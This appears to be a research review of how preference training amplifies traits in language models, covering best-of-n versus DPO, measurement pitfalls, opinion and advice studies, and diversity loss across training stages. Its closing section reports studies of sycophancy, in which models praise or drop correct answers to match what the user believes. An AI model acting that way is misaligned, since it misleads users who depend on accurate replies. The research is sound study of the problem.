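Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that best-of-n selection and penalised training coincide exactly only when the reference model's scores follow one particular distribution. The scores must have a maximum, and U must fall exponentially as the score drops below it. The best-of-n weight, U^(n − 1), is then an exponential function of the score, like the weight in penalised training.

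They also prove that the divergence per token between the methods vanishes for long outputs if the score is a sum of local contributions and n grows exponentially with length. But moving a trait from 50% to 100% takes a total divergence of only 0.69, which is less than a thousandth per token in a reply of a thousand tokens. So two methods could satisfy the theorem and still differ completely in whether the model is warm.

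### Only what the model already writes

Best-of-n only returns replies that the reference model wrote. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare reply depends on its original probability and on the number of draws. A trait's rate after selection can therefore be at most n times its starting rate. With a hundred draws, a trait found in one reply in ten thousand can reach at most one in a hundred, however highly the reward model scores it. Penalised training can amplify a trait much more. At β = 0.01, a preference share of 55% multiplies a trait's odds by about half a billion.

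In theory, penalised training also only reweights existing replies, but in practice it changes parameters that every reply depends on, so it can break links between traits. Suppose that nearly all the reference model's warm replies contain specific advice. A selector that favours warmth will usually pick replies that also contain advice. Training could instead produce a model that writes warm replies without advice, if those score just as well and the algorithm happens to find them first.

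Gui and colleagues found similar side effects on reply length. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on dialogue and summarisation, and compared best-of-8 with DPO and with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap in log-odds between the chosen and the rejected reply. At similar win rates, DPO and IPO changed length far more than best-of-8 did, in some cases nearly doubling it. They explain that such methods can succeed by making both replies in a pair less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further. Other replies must then become more likely, and these tended to be very long.

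BoNBoN trains a model to imitate best-of-n, so that users get the benefit from a single draw. It uses the best and worst of eight replies to each prompt, and combines a loss for imitating the best reply with an IPO loss whose target comes from theory. The target is the average shift in log-odds between the best and worst replies that true best-of-n should produce, which is (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18 for n = 8. Imitation alone improved the model only slightly, and the IPO loss alone lengthened its replies. Together they came close to the win rate of best-of-8 with little change in length. An existing reward model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have agreed. A reward model that favored length more strongly would have made best-of-8 choose longer replies.

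Once a model has learned to imitate selection, its new rate of the trait becomes the starting rate for the next round. Two perfect rounds of best-of-8 with the same reward model amount to best-of-64. In the clean case, a trait that starts at 5% reaches 34% after the first round and 96% after the second. Developers use selection this way. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the method as a common source of preference pairs, in which the best of N candidates becomes the chosen reply. In the paper's simplest versions, where the rejected reply comes from a separate draw, a reward model fitted to such pairs still ranks replies correctly. But its scores depend on N and on the model that wrote the candidates, so the gap between two scores no longer gives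 the log-odds that raters would prefer one reply to the other.

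## How can amplification be measured?

A fairly simple design can measure all four frequencies for one trait in a single training run. Researchers first ask the raters to write their own replies to a set of test prompts, such as the panicking presenter's message. On another day, the same raters compare pairs of model replies, some to the test prompts and some to other prompts used for training. Some pairs appear twice, which helps separate a rater's consistent preferences from chance. The researchers save the model immediately before and after preference training, give both versions the test prompts several hundred times in new conversations, and count the replies that show the trait. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of the change is due to chance.

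Most published studies lack at least one of these parts, most often the raters' own answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets available to researchers typically contain the prompts, the candidate responses and the choice between them, often with timestamps but without reliable rater IDs. Researchers can calculate a preference share from this data, but they cannot determine how the raters themselves would have replied, or whether they disagreed by chance or because of fixed tastes.

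### Comparing outputs with training data

The practice of comparing a model's output rates with the rates in its data comes from image recognition. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, traces the term "bias amplification" to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied a model that labels the activity in a photo and the person doing it. The cook was a woman in 66% of the training photos of cooking. In the model's labels for new photos, the figure was 84%, an amplification of 18 percentage points. Amplification averaged 5 points across the activities that leaned towards one gender. The comparison assumes that the new photos resemble the training photos.

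In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found several faults in this measure. In one dataset, men appear in 56% of the photos with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as linked to men. But men make up about 71% of the people in that dataset, so ovens are actually linked to women. The trained model exaggerated that link, and the measure recorded a fall in bias. The measure also mixes two kinds of error. The share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%, yet the model found keyboards less often than it should have in photos of men. The model was wrongly labeling people with keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky therefore hold either the gender or the object fixed at its true value and measure errors in the other. For a language model, the equivalent is to fix the prompt and count the replies.

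Small technical choices also greatly affected the results. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff at which the model labels a person as a man, so that it predicted men as often as they appeared, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Changing the baseline could even reverse the result. They had a language model fill in the pronoun in sentences about occupations. For the same outputs, amplification was +0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 relative to Wikipedia and −0.125 relative to US employment statistics. They also showed that such measures can vary widely between equally accurate training runs, and found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers reported no error bars.

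A mismatch between test prompts and training captions can also look like amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the gender balance of 62 occupations in a model's images with that in its training images, and found an apparent amplification of 12.57 points. But the training captions often mentioned gender when it was unusual for the job, as in "female mechanic", and the test prompts never did. When they kept only captions without gender words and chose those most similar to the prompts, the apparent amplification fell to 4.35 points. The same problem arises when a researcher compares a chatbot's advice with people's answers to a differently worded survey question.

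### Five statistics and what they miss

Suppose 60% of raters would answer the presenter warmly and the trained model does so 96% of the time, which is the optimum calculated earlier for β = 0.1.

| Statistic | Raters | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 60% | 96% | +36 points |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 3.18 | +2.77 |
| Entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.24 bits | −0.73 bits |
| Chance that two answers match | 52% | 92% | +40 points |
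| Total variation distance | | | 0.36 |

The *difference in rates* is the easiest measure to interpret, because it is the share of users who get a different kind of reply. Its weakness is that a high rate among raters limits how large it can be. If 90% of raters were warm, amplification could not exceed 10 percentage points, however strong the training.

The *difference in log-odds* between the starting and trained rates has no ceiling. The two-reply formula predicts this difference, so anyone with the reward model can compare the measured value with the gap in scores divided by β. But the measure can make a trivial change look large. A trait that goes from one reply in 10,000 to one in 1,000 gains 2.3, as much as a trait that goes from 50% to 91%. The estimate is also infinite if a sample of 200 replies contains no blunt ones.

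*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the answer is. For a trait with rate p, it is −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even split and zero if the answer never varies. It doesn't measure direction, so a model that is blunt 96% of the time and one that is blunt 4% of the time both score 0.24 bits. It has to be calculated on the trait rather than the wording, because a model can express the same opinion in many ways.

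The *probability that two independent answers match* is p² + (1 − p)². In the example, two raters would take the same tone with the presenter 52% of the time, while two presenters who ask the model would get the same tone 92% of the time. This is probably the clearest measure of lost variety, although it doesn't show direction either. The human figure must come from pairs of different people, since one person asked twice will usually give the same answer.

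A *distance between distributions* is useful when there are more than two possible answers. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each answer and halves the sum. It ignores the order of the answers. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, 60% of raters strongly agree with a statement and 40% agree. One model turns every "agree" into "neutral", and another turns every "agree" into "strongly disagree". Both models have a total variation distance of 0.4 from the raters. The Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps the answers moved, which gives 0.4 for the first model and 1.2 for the second. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. These two models would score 0.90 and 0.70 on it.

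Neither distance measures amplification on its own. If raters split 75% to 25%, a model that always gives the majority's answer and a model that gives each answer half the time are both 0.25 away from the raters' split, even though the first has exaggerated the majority preference and the second has erased it.

Pooling different prompts can make any of these statistics misleading. Suppose raters split 60% yes and 40% no on each of 100 questions. A model that always says yes to 60 of the questions and no to the other 40 would match the raters' overall rate, pooled entropy and pooled match probability, even though it never varies its answer to any given question. Calculating each statistic separately for each prompt before averaging avoids this problem.

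People who hold one view tend to hold certain others, and a model could match how people split on every question without reproducing those links. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, drawing 500 answers per question. A model fine-tuned on text from particular social groups came closer to those groups' answers on single questions than a model told to play a member of the group. The role-playing model did slightly better on the correlations between questions, but neither came close to the human pattern.

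### Getting the model's rate right

The format of the question affects the rate measured in the trained model, and researchers disagree about the direction. *GYROval* (2026) contrasts Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that models' multiple-choice answers become closer to random after correction for the order and labels of the options with Kabir and colleagues' finding that cultural alignment effects grow stronger when models can answer freely. It also cites spot checks in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. A forced choice would have counted those five answers as favouring one side. It is safest to use the kind of prompt that users write, count "takes no side" as a separate answer, and give raters the same option.

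Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities as it picks each token, can produce collapse that training did not cause. If the answer is a single letter, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, just as β does in the formula for penalised training. A model that answers yes 60% of the time at temperature 1 does so 69% of the time at 0.5 and always at zero. A test at zero would therefore show total collapse even if the model matched its raters exactly at temperature 1. The effect is harder to predict for long replies, so the two checkpoints need to be tested at the same temperature, preferably the one that users get.

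Asking the model what share of its answers would be warm, or how people would split, cannot replace sampling, because a model can describe a distribution accurately and still fail to sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and was asked 200 times. It answered A every time. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave the right percentages. Over five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03 for the descriptions, and at least 0.43 for all eight ways of asking for one answer at a time. Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. On some targets, the leading answer was so much more probable that a 70-to-30 split would have needed a temperature near 17, and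 the maximum available was 2.

The second experiment is more relevant here, because a model can fail to randomise on command without having one-sided opinions. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and had GPT-4o answer as each of 100 people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the percentages directly. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. Each description fits many real people who disagree with one another, though any one of them might be as consistent as the model was.

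Preference training is only partly responsible. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, on tasks like the 70-to-30 one. The average distance from the target was 0.236 before any fine-tuning, 0.321 after imitation of written answers, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. DPO thus accounts for less than half of the total rise, though these figures don't show what it would do alone, because the stages build on one another. A version of Mistral-7B that, according to public descriptions, had only the imitation stage also did much worse than its base model, at 0.45 against 0.20. Anyone who compared a raw text predictor with a finished chatbot would wrongly attribute the whole rise to preference training, so the first checkpoint has to come from immediately before that stage.

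Liu and colleagues show how much a model's statements about opinion can differ from its answers. They prompted models to predict a group's views on World Values Survey questions, and compared the models' stated percentages with the probabilities they gave to each option when answering. The two measures gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions. In a wider test on three opinion datasets, entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.32 for the models' answers, 0.85 for their stated percentages and 0.75 for people. A researcher who used the stated percentages would conclude that the models were more varied than people, although their answers were much less varied. Liu and colleagues propose blending the two distributions to simulate surveys, but a blend would be a mistake for measuring amplification because it mixes how the model answers with what it has learned about people.

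Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of sampled replies are warm, and researchers often give this job to another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how its errors distort the result. If the judge recognises a share q₁ of the replies that have the trait and a share q₀ of those that don't, then

measured rate = true rate × q₁ + (1 − true rate) × (1 − q₀)

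With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true rise of 66 points, from 30% to 96%, appears as a rise of 40 points, from 48% to 88%. Solving the equation for the true rate corrects the error if people have labelled enough replies to estimate q₁ and q₀. With 100 human-labelled replies of each kind and a true rate of 50%, the corrected figure is still uncertain by about nine points either way, however many replies the judge classifies.

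A judge with constant error rates shrinks a change but preserves its direction. If the error rates differ between checkpoints, the judge can report a change that didn't happen. Suppose a model is warm half the time both before and after training, but its replies have become longer and the judge sometimes mistakes length for warmth. If the judge's accuracy on warm replies (q₁) stays at 0.9 and its accuracy on other replies (q₀) falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the measured rate of warmth rises from 50% to 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a judge whose error rates differed between models. On biology questions, its value of q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one of the paper's comparisons, assuming the same error rates for two models produced a confident estimate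 that the less accurate one was better. People therefore need to label a sample from each checkpoint to measure the judge's error rates on it.

### Getting the raters' share right

Studies without access to the raters often use a survey of the general public instead. If 80% of the raters hold a view, 55% of the public holds it and the model expresses it 78% of the time, the model is 23 points above the public but two points below its raters. A researcher comparing the model with the survey would infer amplification, although the model has only inherited the views of an unusual group. The risk is real, since Williams and colleagues cite evidence that the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models are closer to those of the annotators' demographic groups.

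Asking the actual raters what they prefer gives an unreliable baseline if their answers are unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion. In two RLHF datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing the same number of raters at random would probably have reversed some of those verdicts too. Even so, a baseline that depends this much on which raters are included is too weak to support a claim about a few points of amplification.

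Small panels also make people look more one-sided than they are. If raters as a whole are evenly split and three of them judge each item, all three agree a quarter of the time and they split two to one the rest of the time. The average majority is 75%. A model that gives the majority's answer 75% of the time would seem to match its raters, although it has turned an even split into three to one. Calculating the match probability from pairs of different raters avoids this error. A unanimous panel gives 100% and a divided one gives 33%, and weighting these by how often each occurs gives the correct average of 50%.

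With a hundred independent raters, a share of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. But the raters may not be independent. *Rater State Bias* suggests that shared working conditions could shift their judgements in the same direction, though it offers only a plan for an audit and no results. If the correlation between any two raters were only 0.05, a hundred of them would provide as much information as 17 independent raters, and the margin of error would grow to about 23 points.

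## Are models' opinions and advice more one-sided than people's?

In most comparisons, models' opinions and advice are more one-sided than people's. People give a wider range of answers than a chatbot does about politics, a dilemma at work or the name of a tree, and sometimes a wider range than a hundred chatbots do. But a narrower range doesn't show that models have moved towards the side most raters favour, because a model can also settle on the minority's answer. There is much less evidence about which side models move towards than about how varied their answers are.

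### Opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans in 15 polls between 2017 and 2021. For each question, they recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option's letter, rather than sampling answers. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one, so that they could compare them with the share of respondents who chose each option.

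They scored the match on the Wasserstein scale from the previous section, where 1 is a perfect match. Each of 60 demographic groups resembled the US public more closely than any model did. On most topics, a model's answers matched the public's about as well as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change.

The best-known finding is that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, gave a single answer a probability above 0.99 on most questions, including one about approval of Joe Biden. This was not true of feedback-tuned models in general. AI21's tuned model, for example, behaved much like models with no such tuning.

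A model can score low on this measure just because its answers vary less than people's. Suppose that, on a four-point scale, 55% of people strongly agree with a statement and the other 45% agree. A model that always strongly agrees scores only 0.85, even though it gives the most popular answer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also built an exaggerated version of each political group by assigning nearly all the probability to the group's most popular answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates.

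Santurkar and colleagues also found that the untuned models' opinions matched those of moderates best, while text-davinci-003 matched liberals best (0.72) and people who call themselves very conservative worst (0.66). This leaning fits the make-up of the contractors who rated for InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. But they warn against concluding that the contractors caused it, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models or said who the raters were. Text-davinci-003 also differs from the untuned models in more than preference training.

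Developers can try to restore the missing variety by asking a model to play many different people. Santurkar and colleagues found that this brought modest improvements but left the gaps between groups in place. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that in four newer models, the simulated groups differed far too much from one another, while the members of each group differed too little. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to 67% among the people the models played.

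### Advice on everyday dilemmas

Multiple-choice polls differ greatly from how people use chatbots. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, studied free-text advice using a method they call STAR. They began with 260 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They kept the 155 that made sense as advice and had a language model write 16 dilemmas for each. In one dilemma, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team and asks whether to admit it. Every dilemma has two possible actions, only one of which shows the trait. After three reviewers checked each dilemma, 2,262 remained. Ten other annotators then chose the better action in each.

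Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times at a temperature of 1 and was told to commit to one action. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the replies, and its labels matched the researchers' on all 100 they checked. Agreement is the share of answers that favour the more popular action, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. Where the annotators split evenly, agreement among a single model's replies averaged more than 91%. Agreement among one reply from each of ten models from different families never fell below 83%.

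Small samples exaggerate agreement a little. By this measure, a fair coin averages 59% over 20 tosses and 62% over ten, both well below the models' figures. The 91% figure is weaker evidence of one-sidedness because it compares one model with ten people, and one person asked 20 times would probably be consistent too. The 83% figure is stronger evidence because it compares ten models with ten people. Someone who asks a second chatbot for its opinion will usually get the same one, at least if they insist on a clear recommendation. Otherwise, many models would probably set out both options.

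Even when models agree with each other, they sometimes disagree with people. Where eight of the ten annotators chose the same action, even the strongest models recommended the other one in 15 to 20% of cases, and many small models did barely better than chance. Grok 4 recommended booking a trip to Iceland in a five-minute flash sale, while all ten annotators would tell the person to check their savings and work schedule first. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended that the frightened manager admit the fear, while nine of the ten annotators would recommend hiding it. Some of the mismatches in the eight-to-two group are probably noise, since ten people drawn from an evenly divided public will split eight to two about 9% of the time, but that can't explain the Iceland case, where all ten agreed.

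These results don't measure amplification, because the annotators did not train the models. The raters who did train Claude Sonnet 4 may have liked advice about showing vulnerability, in which case the model could match their preferences while differing from the annotators'. The study also includes no checkpoints from before preference training, so it doesn't show when the models became so uniform.

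A researcher also can't learn a model's leanings by asking it about them. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time on dilemmas that divided the annotators.

### One word out of thousands

Raters may prefer one political view or piece of advice to another, but probably few care whether a model names an oak or a maple. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree." Each model answered each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1, which produced about 78,000 usable answers.

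In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees and hammer for 95% of the tools. When the prompt was only to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Oak also led 95% of the time when the models could reply at any length, so the one-word limit did not create the pattern for trees.

Parikh compared the models with American students from older research, who had listed as many members of a category as they could. Parikh used the first item on each list. The models were more concentrated than the students in 18 of 20 shared categories. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students named an oak first. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named their own and the models spread their answers across Japan, France and Canada. The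 models' answers also depended a good deal on wording. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt asked for a precious stone. Parikh therefore repeated the test for six categories on 44 models, using the exact words the students had seen.

The census also found that the models agreed with one another more than the students did, but often on different answers. When Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes on average and 34% of the students'. The two groups shared a top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories where they could be compared. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but it appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

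The models' favourite word was the most common of the words they offered in only 14 of the 96 categories, which suggests that they don't simply repeat the most common words in their training text. If they had chosen among the words they offered in proportion to how often people write them, the favourite would have taken 12% of the answers on average instead of 63%.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

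Early evidence suggested that preference training made models' replies less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF reduced variety both among replies to one prompt and across different prompts. Later researchers disagreed about which training stage reduced variety most. Some found the steepest loss at DPO, in storytelling, and others at the imitation stage, in reasoning.

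Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a successor to the OLMo-2 model that Jang and colleagues had followed through its training stages. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. Two versions of the model, Think and Instruct, went through imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. Think first imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and lost 62% of the original variety at that stage. It lost another 4% at DPO and regained 4% at reinforcement learning. Instruct, which learned from a broader range of sources, lost 38% at imitation, 23% at DPO and 5% at reinforcement learning.

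Parikh gave the one-word prompts to the checkpoints of three open models, 20 times each, and measured the entropy of the answers. The shares below are each stage's loss divided by the total loss. A negative figure means the stage made answers more varied or, in the last row, brought them closer to the target.

| Model | Source | Measure | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
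| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | Differences in meaning | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | Differences in meaning | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | Parikh | Entropy of one-word answers | 88% | 10% | 3% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | Parikh | Entropy of one-word answers | 73% | 24% | 4% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | Parikh | Entropy of one-word answers | 108% | 5% | −13% |
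| OLMo-2 | Jang and colleagues | Distance from a requested split | 41% | 44% | 15% |

Imitation accounts for most of the narrowing in five of the six rows. DPO accounts for between 5% and 44%, which is too wide a range to give a general figure. Parikh also cites a 2026 paper by Mingyi Liu, *The Alignment Tax*, which uses a different measure and attributes the narrowing to preference training.

The comparison with a raw text predictor probably overstates the effect of imitation, because part of the change is learning to answer a question at all. Parikh checked this using the probabilities that each raw model gave to the six or so most popular answers in a category. The raw models already ranked the favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32B model, imitation did not raise that figure, but it increased the favourite's average share of the probability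 from 44% to 58%. So pretraining had largely determined which answer was most likely, and imitation made that answer more likely still.

By contrast, the preference stage made the cliché "serendipity" rarer. The raw 32B model never picked the word in 199 attempts. After imitation it was the most common choice, at 14%. DPO then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

The same base model can also end up giving narrow or varied answers depending on what the developer does after pretraining. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but the first gave eight identical answers in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories and the second did so in only 7. Most of the difference came from how widely the two models sampled, and it shrank when Parikh set the temperature to zero.

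These results are weaker evidence about human raters than they appear to be in the table. GPT models, not people, judged some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, and the reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check. The findings apply to that kind of training and don't strongly support the conclusion that human ratings narrow a model only slightly. The same limit applies to RL-Zero, a set of Olmo 3 models that skipped imitation and DPO. They kept 93% of the original variety, so reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much. But they learned from signals such as correctness and instruction-following, and they solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

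Some narrowing is also clearly good because it removes wrong answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, this accounted for more than 90% of the lost variety. But on a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct replies. Variety fell most steeply on contested questions, which have no wrong answers to remove. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values, Think lost 78% of its variety.

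Even that doesn't prove that Think was left with one opinion. Its replies to PRISM still contradicted one another more than they implied one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several stances or incoherence. They say their measures can't identify which perspectives disappear, so finding the direction of any shift requires classifying the stances.

### Which stage moves the stance?

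Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the stances in models' answers at many points during training. They built a set of 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration. They drew five answers to each question from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Their own judgements matched GPT-4o's on 92% of a sample.

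Training the models to imitate example answers quickly moved them towards whatever stance was common in the data. The researchers trained the same models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Neither dataset was made to teach opinions, but about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training, while Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15 points.

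Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training, using two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms: PPO (the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF), DPO, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They conclude that this stage caused little or no drift, because the chosen and rejected replies in these datasets take nearly the same stances and differ mainly in style. That fits the formula for penalised training, in which a trait that raters neither favour nor disfavour keeps its starting odds.

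However, some of the paper's own figures show more than "little or no drift". After training on UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 27 points with SimPO and by 20 with PPO. Neutral answers fell by between 5 and 24 points in all nine reported combinations of algorithm and topic. If the chosen replies were no more supportive than the rejected ones, the shift may have come from a preference for some other quality, such as directness, that tends to go with taking a side. UltraFeedback's ratings came from AI models, so this is not a case of people's opinions spreading to a model.

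They then tested preference data that did favour one side. For 9,453 prompts, a language model wrote one supportive and one opposing reply, and the researchers labelled the same side as the winner every time. When support always won, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. When opposition always won, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but not far enough to make it the model's main stance. The theory predicts this for a model that starts out supportive, because training multiplies the starting odds. SimPO raised support by 15 points when support won.

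PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, although in theory it has the same optimum as DPO, so at least one of the two must have stopped well short of it. Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the reference model, the opposite of what the formula predicts. These runs are therefore poor evidence for the formula's exact numbers.

The experiment shows that preference training can push a model's stance towards the side that wins the comparisons, and that this effect depends on the algorithm and on where the model starts. But the preferred side won every comparison, and training can't amplify a share of 100%, so the experiment doesn't show how training would affect a view that 55 or 60% of raters favour.

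## How does a mild preference for agreement become sycophancy?

The model expressed the stances in the last section no matter who was asking. A sycophantic model endorses a view because the user holds it, and might endorse the opposite view for someone else. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to comment on an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colors. Claude 2 praised the argument's logic when the user claimed to like it, but objected that the argument rested on a flawed premise when the user claimed to dislike it.

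All five assistants in the study, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, behaved this way to some degree. After a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 admitted to a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%, often when the first answer had been correct. Developers had used human feedback to train all five, so preference training is an obvious possible cause. For it to be the cause, raters would have to favour agreement, the reward model would have to learn this from their choices, and optimisation would have to make agreement more common.

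### What raters choose

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up the features' effects on the log-odds that a rater chose one reply over the other. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

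Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won a comparison, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. The effect was small, since a single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about six percentage points. A reply that matched the user's beliefs and was otherwise equal would therefore win at most about 56% of the time. By the formula for penalised training, a 56% win rate is enough at β = 0.1 to raise a trait from 50% of replies to 92%, or from 10% to 55%.

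Agreeing and correcting replies usually differ in other ways too, though. Truthful replies also won more often in the regression, so endorsing a user's mistake makes a reply more likely to win because it agrees, but less likely to win because it is false. These effects could roughly cancel. When a user asks for an opinion on a poem, there is no fact to get wrong, so little offsets the preference for agreement.

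The feature is also broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Giving a lentil recipe to a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas matches the user's preferences without flattering them.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowd-workers compared each pair of replies, one that agreed convincingly with the user and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The researchers measured this difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that the misconception was true.

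This test favoured the false replies. The researchers had told a model to argue deceptively for each misconception, then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. They did not select the corrections this way, and they did not allow the crowd-workers to look anything up. The result therefore shows that a persuasive case can fool raters, but not that raters prefer replies that agree with the user.

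Neither experiment measured the rater share, because nobody asked the raters how they themselves would have answered the mistaken user. In the rest of this section, "amplification" means a rise above the starting rate.

### What the reward model learns

Shapira and colleagues' covariance rule predicts how optimisation changes a trait once the scores are fixed. They also worked out when raters' choices lead to higher scores for agreement. For a given message from a mistaken user, they pair every agreeing reply with every correcting reply and convert the share of raters who choose the agreeing reply in each pair into log-odds. They then average these log-odds, giving more weight to replies that the reference model writes more often. By their Theorem 4, if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies have a higher average score than correcting replies exactly when the average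 log-odds are above zero.

The theorem is close to a restatement, since a score gap in the Bradley-Terry model is itself a log-odds. But it shows why winning most comparisons isn't enough, as with the earlier warm replies that usually won but occasionally contained an insult. In log-odds, winning 60% of the time counts for 0.41, while losing 99% of the time counts for −4.60. One agreeing reply that tells a user with chest pain to go for a run could therefore outweigh eleven sensible-sounding ones. As with the insults, this makes agreement rarer only when optimisation is very weak.

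Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Theorem 5 allows for that. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting the share of raters who choose the agreeing reply, and suppose that all the true and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

gap in average scores ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the average log-odds are 0.24 (a share of 56%) and δ is 10%, the theorem guarantees higher scores for agreement only when the reward model's average error is below about two percentage points. So a reward model could fail to learn a preference as mild as the one in HH-RLHF, or could score agreement higher even when its raters slightly favour correction.

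The average applies to one message at a time, and it can be above zero for users on both sides of a dispute. Raters may favour a reply that agrees with a user who wants less immigration and also one that agrees with a user who wants more. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn to favour agreement even from data that cover both sides. Balancing the political opinions in a dataset therefore won't necessarily remove sycophancy.

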